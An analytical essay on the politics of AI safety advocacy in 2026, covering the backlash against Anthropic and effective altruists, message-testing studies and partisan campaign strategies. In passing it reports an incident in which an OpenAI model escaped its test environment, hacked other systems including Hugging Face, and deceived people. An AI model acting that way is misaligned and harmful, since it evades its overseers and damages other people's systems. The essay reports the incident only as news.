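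The argument about large companies deserves more attention than advocates usually give it. Vance asked why the biggest AI companies were suddenly begging for regulation and suggested that it might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors. Amodei's plan includes an agreement among rival companies to limit the pace of progress. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Dossier's word "cartel" is therefore not absurd, though such an agreement could still be worth having.

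The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the planned sale doesn't explain Coxon's resignation very well, since he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. It doesn't explain Altman's and Musk's support well either, because both ran competitors.

Trump also argued that a slowdown would give China the lead. The Indian Express notes that Amodei wanted to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping China from copying American models. Those measures might not be enough, particularly if American companies slowed down before anyone could verify what Chinese companies were doing.

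Trump also claimed that the advocates were playing into China's hands, which is harder to defend. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The editorial does not rule out that China would benefit from a slowdown, but it hardly suggests that China welcomed the proposal.

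### Replies from Anthropic and effective altruists

After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic said that it had always been open about AI's benefits and risks, and that the industry would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" to coordinate the pace of releases. Daniela Amodei had told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Dario Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement.

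These denials probably did little good. Journalists at Time had found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders, so opponents could present each denial as concealment. The denials also did not answer Sacks's main charge, that the company wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford, although the revenue exemption in SB 53 did.

Organizations in the movement were more open. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in November that "our ideas are just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the movement could explain itself better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can said it was good that the movement had no leader, though this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

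Both men are defending their own organizations, and attendance at a conference of supporters is weak evidence of other people's views. The criticism was not purely partisan, since a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

### Was the tone to blame?

The alarming statements gave opponents an occasion to speak and something to quote. The Dossier says the slowdown campaign "provoked a backlash", and Sankar built his essay around Coxon's warning. International Business Times describes Trump's remarks as a direct response to Amodei's essay.

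But opponents also attacked statements and bills that were much less alarming.

| Statement or bill | Tone | Demand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, March 2023 | Everyone will die | Worldwide ban enforced by governments | Laughter at a briefing; use in Andreessen's essay |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Little alarm in the text | Safety plans and incident reports | More than $8 million spent against its sponsor |
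| Clark's essay, October 2025 | Optimism with "appropriate fear" | More disclosure | Attack by the White House AI czar the next day |
| Coxon's posts, 8 September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Coordination, perhaps a temporary ban | Criticism from executives and Sacks |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Catastrophic damage is possible | Outside evaluators and limits on pace | Attack by the president within two days |

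Opponents' response seems to follow power more closely than tone. If tone were the main cause, Yudkowsky should have drawn the strongest response and the RAISE Act hardly any. But Clark and Amodei help run one of the leading AI companies and the RAISE Act was on its way to becoming law, while Yudkowsky had neither a company nor a bill. Meyer and Staggenborg's theory that countermovements respond to a movement's chances of success would predict this pattern.

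The comparison has weaknesses. Sacks had no government job in 2023, and the administration then in office was preparing its own AI order, so nobody knows how a Trump White House would have received the TIME essay. Clark's essay is also not entirely mild, since he put "fear" in the title and called AI a creature. The RAISE Act is a better example of mildness. Opponents could still have fought it because they associated it with people who warned of extinction, but its cost to the industry would have been reason enough.

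Some of the hostility concerned the military's use of AI rather than warnings of extinction. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took formal action against Anthropic on 27 February 2026. The action followed weeks of conflict over the military's use of Anthropic's models, and the administration then turned to OpenAI (Mediafax's *Gavin Kliger, fost oficial DOGE, numit în fruntea proiectelor AI ale Pentagonului*). Forlini quotes Hegseth accusing effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. That complaint fits the contract dispute much better than the debate about superintelligence.

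Conservative writers had also argued against effective altruism before September. A column on Townhall, online by June 2026, called effective altruists a direct threat to American innovation. In July, Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) republished an essay by William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Thibeau argued that effective altruists treat people's love for their own families as a defect, a claim similar to the memo's line about shrimp.

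Thibeau's proposals show that his dislike of the movement had little to do with opposing oversight. He wanted AI companies with federal contracts to disclose the instructions and values trained into their models, and to let the government audit them. Safety advocates ask for similar things. But in *misanthropic altruism*, published in Compact, he also called for companies to certify that systems sold to the government would carry out lawful orders without an engineer's veto.

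Dispatches reports that in June Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional slowdown. No campaign on the scale of September's followed. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Coxon's posts had reached a huge audience, rival executives had endorsed a slowdown, and the election was three months closer. Any of these could have made the president respond, and they came too close together to separate their effects.

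Alarming statements also led some people to support regulation, including some who did not believe them. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that Anthropic employees who seemed willing to risk a catastrophe were his "last straw", and that the companies were "far too weird" to act reasonably. The White House official had also called Anthropic "weird", but Newport drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the government to intervene.

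According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, advocates switched from the name "AI safety" to "AI alignment" after others began using the older name for different work, then lost control of the new name too. More careful wording from Coxon might have denied Trump and Sankar their best material in September, but it would not have removed the industry's reasons to fight the RAISE Act or resolved the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

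### After the campaign

Anthropic and other companies signed the White House accord with Trump fifteen days after he called the warnings a hoax. Although the administration had attacked effective altruism, the accord's voluntary commitments included outside evaluation, which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for on 12 September. The administration did not accept a slowdown or binding rules, which opponents most wanted to avoid.

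The campaign did not win the midterms for Republicans, although the cost of living affected the result far more than AI did. Congress continued to work on legislation with sponsors from both parties.

In his November essay, Amodei praised the administration's incident hotline with China and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He then asked for more than he had in September, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. He also proposed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and wider controls on the pace of progress.

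He also wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and rejected the idea that building it was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on the choices companies and governments make. That argument is easier to turn into a law than Hubinger's 10% figure, and harder to call a hoax, but Amodei's demands had become more expensive for the industry.

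## Experiments on messages and messengers

Milder wording might change how voters respond to AI safety advocates, though it probably would not have won over the White House or the AI industry. Researchers can test the effect on voters by randomly assigning people different messages and comparing their answers. In the tests so far, people have generally responded more to warnings about jobs and children than to warnings about extinction. Few of the tests used random assignment, though, and when one team questioned its participants again about two months later, the effect was gone.

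### Speeches about AI and jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest experiment, which was part of the survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that found limited public knowledge of AI. In October and early November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech.

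In the optimistic speech, the politician promised to promote automation and AI, saying they would raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic one, he expected fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. The politician had no party and never mentioned catastrophe or loss of control.

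Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene (64% with no speech) | Willing to sign a petition (45% with no speech) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
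| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. The rise in Germany was only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The speeches mostly moved people away from what they already believed. For example, the pessimistic speech increased concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic.

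Battiston and colleagues registered their plan in advance and received no money from AI companies or safety groups. The Province of Bolzano in Italy paid for the study, and the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin pays Battiston's salary. The main weakness is that some people assigned to read a speech dropped out when they had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. They tended to be younger and less educated, so the groups were no longer perfectly alike. The results were slightly stronger after the researchers adjusted for this.

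### How the petition measure worked

The researchers wrote three petitions to match the three speeches and posted them on the petition website Change.org. They added about 30 fake signatures to each so that nobody would worry about being the only signer. During the survey, participants saw the titles, could open a picture of each petition, and chose one or none to sign. At the end, they got a link to the petition they had chosen.

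About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only 320 people did so on Change.org, which is about 3% of participants and about one in fifteen of those who said they would. Of the 320, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the speech each person had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

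The study's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is broader than its results. Willingness to sign fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches but not after the pessimistic one, which most resembles what an advocate would say. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by about 7 points.

The researchers also conclude that the speeches reduced polarization, meaning that people who were willing to sign a petition became more likely to choose the balanced one over the other two. They did not measure a gap between parties, although they did check whether the effects differed between people on the left and right and found no significant difference. A speech by a politician with no party is weak evidence of what would happen if Trump or a leading Democrat gave it.

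### Explaining AI as a source of bias

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes a larger research program with 8,255 Americans in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Of these, 7,867 took part in three online experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing, then compared the groups' understanding of AI and their support for policies to prevent harm.

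The messages were all about bias in AI. In interviews, for instance, the researchers tried comparing AI to an amplifier that boosts distortions already in the data, and to a game whose rules favor certain players. These frames suit critics of AI's present harms. The experiments ended just as the pause letter brought extinction to public attention, and they don't show how safety advocates should talk about losing control of AI.

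In a pilot test, 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI as a process for finding patterns in data, and on average they understood AI better afterward. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. However, every group read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. If the effect is real, it could create a problem for safety advocates, because someone who thinks of AI as pattern-finding software may find it easier to believe that it can be biased than that it could escape human control.

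### Ranking the themes

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared extinction directly with other themes. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, testing three messages on each of six subjects: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked those most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times and saw each message about three times.

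Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

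This method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but it measures only their relative appeal. A message that people chose as the strongest 20 times and the weakest 35 times in 100 appearances would get a negative score, but it might still persuade someone who read it alone. The study had no control group that read no message, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages made people less willing to act or were only less effective than the other messages.

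The ranking also rests on only three messages per theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. Three better messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's rank, though perhaps not above jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations with an interest in the subject, including the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. They do not name a funder. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this explains responses to AI.

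A British study using a different method also found that existential risk was a weak theme. The research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 adults through YouGov in November and December 2025 for UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI*. Participants moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they heard five messages. A message about protecting creators' copyright averaged 75, and one about protecting workers averaged 72. The existential risk message did worse, and the researchers thought it felt speculative because its stakes were so dramatic.

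### Why some people reject the extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

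| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection may be partly a reaction to the statement's wording. Many people complained that AI was not as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic, a comparison the statement had invited. Some of them might have accepted a warning without that comparison. Younger people were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, compared with 28% of older people), and many respondents named climate change. People's stated reasons are not always what produced their opinions, so these answers only suggest ideas to test in an experiment.

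The objection that AI is not a threat yet is also the one events are most likely to weaken. Three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one respondent pointed out that Siri could not even transcribe text messages reliably.

### Company leaders and the Hugging Face attack

The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time of the attack. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes sessions with groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, then discussed what they had heard.

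In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the new account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

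These were small discussion groups, and nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the attack. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid. In the August script, the researchers also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that it is dehumanizing, and openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different set of participants, could have contributed to the better response.

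The finding is still plausible. Listeners have reason to wonder what an executive is selling when he warns about his own product, but they can judge an attack without trusting him. The finding also fits the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which people ranked concrete harms above abstract ones. The groups met before the president made Amodei a partisan figure in September's dispute, so Amodei may now find conservatives even harder to persuade.

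Participants in July supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included federal tests of AI systems, reports of dangerous incidents, a way to shut AI down in a crisis, and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men doubted that China would restrain itself, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

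### Famous words without famous names

The conservative Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against preemption, tested statements by well-known people in a survey of nearly 6,200 Americans. Respondents saw the quotations in random order, without the speakers' names (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*).

| Whose words | Main point | Agree |
|---|---|---|
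| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | Government must cut red tape so American AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Opinion on Andreessen's statement was almost evenly split, with 31% disagreeing. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's, which suggests that people like the promise of scientific progress more than the idea that they have a duty to build AI.

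Participants did not know who was speaking, so the results do not show whether the Pope is a better messenger than a senator. They are not a fair comparison of wording either, because even someone who wants no regulation at all could agree that engineers should have moral discernment. Hawley's much harsher claim got less agreement, but agreeing with it committed people to more. Toscano and Stone do not report these answers by party.

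The best evidence here about party comes from a randomized experiment about candidates for Congress. Each participant read about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The candidate supported either making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers.

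Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who wanted companies to be liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, both Republican and Democratic voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but Republican voters in the states where he did worst favored such candidates.

Toscano and Stone warn readers to take what people say about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". Because the experiment measured support for candidates, it shows that a Republican candidate may lose some support by favoring preemption. It does not fill the research gap on party cues, since it did not test whether Republican voters would come to favor preemption because their leaders do.

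### Corporate power, from Greens to Reform

UK Compass claims to have found one frame that unites the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing populist Reform UK. The survey asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 64% chose the first option and 27% chose the second. The first option was chosen by 90% of Green voters, 62% of Labour voters, 55% of Reform voters and 47% of Conservatives.

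The result is less useful to AI safety advocates than UK Compass suggests. Neither option mentioned AI, and the researchers did not assign some people to read about AI regulation as a check on billionaires and others to read a different argument for it. A Reform voter who dislikes billionaires may also dislike a new regulator. Majorities of Green and Reform voters chose the same answer, but there was still a 35-point gap between the two groups. The report nevertheless advises funders to build cross-party campaigns that present AI regulation as a check on billionaires.

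Inequality was one of the weaker themes in the American ranking. The difference could come from the country, the method or the wording. Wording could matter because people may resent a few powerful owners more than they worry about inequality in general.

The British survey also measured how people viewed possible messengers. Independent regulators had a net favorability of +26, while American AI companies had −33. Musk was popular with 44% of Reform voters but only 3% of Greens. In focus groups with 48 people, nobody could name a person they trusted on AI. Popular messengers aren't necessarily persuasive, but a campaign seeking both Green and Reform voters would have good reason to leave Musk out.

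### Moral reframing

The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer developed a different approach, which they call moral reframing. The speaker defends the same policy with values that the audience holds. A campaign that switches between job losses and harm to children, by contrast, changes which harm it addresses.

The idea builds on research suggesting that American liberals base moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Feinberg and Willer found that most arguments for protecting the environment were about harm and care. When they had people read a message that appealed to purity by describing pollution as contamination, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

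*From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) extended this to other issues and to both sides. Conservatives became more favorable to same-sex marriage when they read that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals became more favorable to military spending when the argument was about fairness. People rarely make such arguments unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to values that conservatives were more likely to hold.

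None of the AI studies discussed here tests moral reframing. To test it, researchers would describe the same safety test to everyone but randomly vary whether the reason given is that it prevents suffering, protects the country from its enemies, or defends the special worth of human life. They would then compare the effects on Democrats and Republicans. The Pope's words about "reverence for life" are close to the last of these reasons, but everyone in the survey read them, and they were not an argument for any law.

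Moral reframing may also be harder for a movement with a public record. Participants in Feinberg and Willer's experiments knew little about who had written the arguments. Republicans who have heard for months that AI safety is a project of effective altruists may not believe an appeal to patriotism from a group that effective altruists fund. The same words might work better from a veteran or a pastor, which experiments could also test.

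### The results together

In the table, "party difference" includes differences between voters for opposing candidates and between self-described liberals and conservatives. A dash means the study reports no separate result.

| Frame or messenger | Test | Result | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Randomized speeches (Battiston and colleagues) | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points | No significant left–right difference |
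| Jobs | Ranking (Trippenbach and colleagues) | First of six themes | — |
| Children | Same ranking | Second of six | — |
| Children | Randomized candidates (Toscano and Stone) | More support for candidates who favor liability | Trump and Harris voters both favorable |
| National security | Same ranking | Third of six, for messages on weapons of mass destruction | More appealing to Trump voters |
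| National security | Small groups (Engagious) | Worry about China and advanced chips | Conservatives more concerned |
| Corporate power | Poll question (UK Compass) | 64% for reining in billionaires | Greens 90%, Reform 55% |
| Catastrophe, in general terms | Same ranking | Last of six | — |
| Catastrophe, with the Hugging Face attack | Small groups | More plausible than in the earlier script | Conservatives had rejected the earlier script |
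| AI company leaders | Small groups | Mixed | Fairly convincing to liberals, not to conservatives |
| Republican candidate who favors preemption | Randomized candidates | Loses support in the most pro-Trump states | Voters of both parties there unfavorable |

Messages about jobs and children have the best support, since each did well in a randomized experiment and in the ranking. Leading with the Hugging Face attack is promising, but the evidence comes from a few discussions. The evidence for messages about corporate power is even weaker.

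### What nobody has tested

In politics, people hear an argument and then hear someone attack it. Research on other issues by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that a message moves opinion less when people also hear a strong message on the other side. Engagious played an optimistic script about AI to its groups, who found it weak, but an advocate's research firm may not write the best version of the opponents' case. The balanced speech in the three-country experiment comes closest to a fair test. People who read both sides wanted more intervention than those who read nothing, though the effect was smaller than after the pessimistic speech alone. They were also less willing to sign a petition.

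The invented politician was also easier to believe than a real one would be. If Trump had rejected the pessimistic speech the next day, some Republicans would probably have followed him. A useful experiment would give people a message about jobs or the Hugging Face attack, then tell some of them that their party's leaders opposed regulation. If one message kept more of its effect than the others among the people told this, advocates would have good reason to prefer it, even if its initial effect was smaller.

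Effects also fade. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, the speeches no longer made a detectable difference to whether people wanted politicians to intervene or to which policies they preferred. The smaller sample would have made a weak effect hard to find, and Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had happened in the meantime. Still, a single short speech probably has little lasting effect. Campaigns repeat their messages for months, and no study has measured how that repetition affects opinion on AI.

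The largest gap is in evidence about behavior, since nobody has randomly assigned a message about AI and then recorded who called a legislator, gave money or voted differently. Trippenbach and colleagues offer one indirect clue from Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 when news spread that a 16-year-old had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. But a search is a very small action, and other news that month could have contributed to the rise.

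### Support for which policies?

People who support regulation because they fear for their jobs or children may want different rules from the ones safety advocates want. A worried parent may be satisfied with age checks on chatbots, and a worried worker with retraining. Neither measure would stop a company from releasing a model that could attack computer networks. Idaho's bill on risk software similarly lost its original purpose because the argument for it changed.

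The experiment on jobs gives this objection some support. The pessimistic speech clearly raised demand for intervention, but it did little to steer people toward particular policies. Among participants who passed an attention check, it increased support for constraints on large technology companies by 2.5 points, and the optimistic speech increased it by 2.4. The pessimistic speech did make people more favorable to a tax on robots than the optimistic speech did, but such a tax is a reasonable response to job losses and is unrelated to testing frontier models.

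Trippenbach and colleagues answer that laws made to prevent one harm can help prevent another. A law passed after a teenager's suicide could require pre-release tests and independent audits, establish liability, and protect whistleblowers, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that legislators might stop at parental controls, and that opponents could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Their answer therefore depends on advocates getting broad requirements into the first bill, even though a narrow bill would be easier to pass.

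UK Compass is more worried about this outcome. Its researchers argue that companies gain if children's safety becomes the only acceptable reason to regulate AI, because age checks and content filters do not threaten their main business. The researchers want advocates to treat children's safety as one part of a wider program.

Liability may be the easiest policy to extend from familiar harms to catastrophic ones, because many people seem willing to apply the same rule to both. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face major fines. 70% supported fines if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. But liability applies after the harm, and a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could not pay for it.

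Engagious' groups supported all six policies, which suggests that advocates may not need to convince people of catastrophic risk before asking for tests and incident reports. That support might be shallow, since the groups did not have to choose between policies. Researchers could test this by giving people a message about children, jobs or the Hugging Face attack, then making them choose between a bill on chatbots for minors and one on testing frontier models. If the message about children won more support for regulation but nearly all of it went to the chatbot bill, the message would help advocates protect children, but those trying to prevent catastrophe would do better with another one.

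## Nonpartisanship or alliance with a party

Advocates also have to decide who should deliver their messages and which politicians to work with. They can take no party's side, run separate campaigns inside each party, ally with the more receptive party (now the Democrats), or join populists on the left and right against the AI companies. By December 2026, organizations were openly pursuing all of these strategies except an alliance with one party, though some had moved toward one without announcing it.

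### Taking no side

Some advocates favor strict nonpartisanship because one party rarely controls the House, the Senate and the presidency for long. If either party came to oppose AI safety on principle, advocates could pass little while it held any of the three, and could lose earlier laws when it held them all. They want people of many backgrounds to speak for AI safety, so that neither party sees it as the other's cause. Some would also keep their distance from work on biased AI, which many conservatives associate with the left, without attacking it.

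The ozone layer is an encouraging precedent for bipartisan action. In 1988 the Senate voted 83–0 to ratify the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and President Ronald Reagan supported it. But chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and the president was not calling the problem a hoax.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, lists "maintaining America's lead" and "avoiding regulatory capture" among its principles, which opponents of AI rules say they want too. ARI names its donors, who include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and Brad Carson, and says it runs independently of them. Opponents can still use the donor list against ARI, because Dustin Moskovitz, who gave heavily to Kamala Harris, funds Coefficient Giving, and Carson is a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First.

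The best-documented attempt to recruit legislators from every party is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. ControlAI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. Its staff brief each one privately on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a short public statement. By May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach*. About three staff members did this work, holding more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, nearly half signed afterward.

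ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names supporters who include a former Conservative minister for AI, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, and Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. Its wording probably helps attract support across parties. It praises specialized AI for boosting growth and public services, and asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation". A Labour MP can therefore sign without opposing the Labour government.

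That works out to about 94 signatories a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, the climate campaign that lgonza considers most comparable. The comparison comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. They declare this conflict of interest and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a major effective altruist donor, among ControlAI's existing backers.

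A signature also commits a politician to much less than a vote. Only 11 MPs sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Ministers have far more control over British legislation than backbenchers do. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry over five quarters, compared with about one with ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

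ControlAI's smaller American operation briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. American legislators, unlike most British ones, worry that a super PAC could spend millions against them in a primary, and a group that stays out of elections cannot protect them from that.

### Separate messengers in each party

Another approach is for members of each party to persuade their own side. *Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, describes a successful case in which conservatives with strong credentials, including evangelicals and opponents of high taxes, told other conservatives that mass imprisonment was expensive big government. In December 2018 Trump signed the First Step Act, which reduced some federal sentences, after the Senate passed it 87–12. It is encouraging that the same president signed it, but crime had been falling for years,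 and the bill did not threaten an industry as rich as AI.

Humans First tried to be nonpartisan before it took this approach. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, incubated the group and lent it money. Humans First launched in March 2026 with one branch for the left and one for the right. At a meeting in a New York church hall, Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, appeared alongside an organizer known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump.

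A month later, Humans First became a purely conservative organization under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the Trump rally of 6 January 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the nonpartisan version "just wasn't going to work" because the left and right use different language and operate differently. In Transformer's view, criticism from accelerationists, some of whom the president listens to, also played a significant part in the change. Allen left over the split.

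Kremer can make arguments that would sound odd from an effective altruist. In an op-ed, Kremer (2026) praised Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn for standing up to "Big Tech billionaires" and wrote that safeguards would put America first. Spitfire News reports that Humans First also supported Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which passed the Florida Senate. In May, more than 60 allies of Trump signed the group's letter asking him to require testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Two weeks later, Trump signed an order that made such testing voluntary. He had already been considering tests, so it is unclear whether the letter influenced him.

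The group's conservative name has not ended the attacks. Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier said that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published by the conservative Daily Wire, accused the group of organizing its protests through a "leftist network".

The critics are right about where Humans First came from. It has not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. Coefficient Giving donated more than $10.5 million to the Center for AI Safety between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

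Humans First has genuine supporters despite its origins. At a July protest against a data center in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter met Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. They had come to stop the data center, and few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. The protest is evidence of real anger, but not of a conservative movement for AI safety.

Family groups have a more obvious reason to care about AI and fewer links to the older safety movement. Besides the Institute for Family Studies, they include ABF, which calls itself pro-innovation and pro-family. Its launch announcement, reposted in Content Engine's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, reports that 77% of likely voters preferred a candidate who supported innovation and wanted safeguards, especially for minors, while 13% preferred one who rejected restrictions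 because of China. The first candidate's support for innovation made that choice easier.

### Public First's two arms

Public First has built the largest version of this strategy. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the nonprofit Public First Action and its ties to three political committees. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First PAC works with both parties. A Republican who votes for AI rules can get help from a committee with a Republican leader, and the Democratic committee can campaign against Trump without involving that Republican. Carson said the money sends a message that no official who backs safeguards "will stand alone".

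The figures below come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and the leaders' names come from Citation Needed.

| | Defending Our Values | Jobs and Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Chris Stewart, former Republican congressman from Utah | Brad Carson, former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma |
| Spent on races by 1 December 2026 | $7.88 million | $18.49 million |
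| Largest race | Carlos De La Cruz, $1.49 million | Alex Bores, $15.03 million |
| Spent on all other races | $6.39 million | $3.46 million |
| Share of funds from other Public First groups | 98% | 94% |

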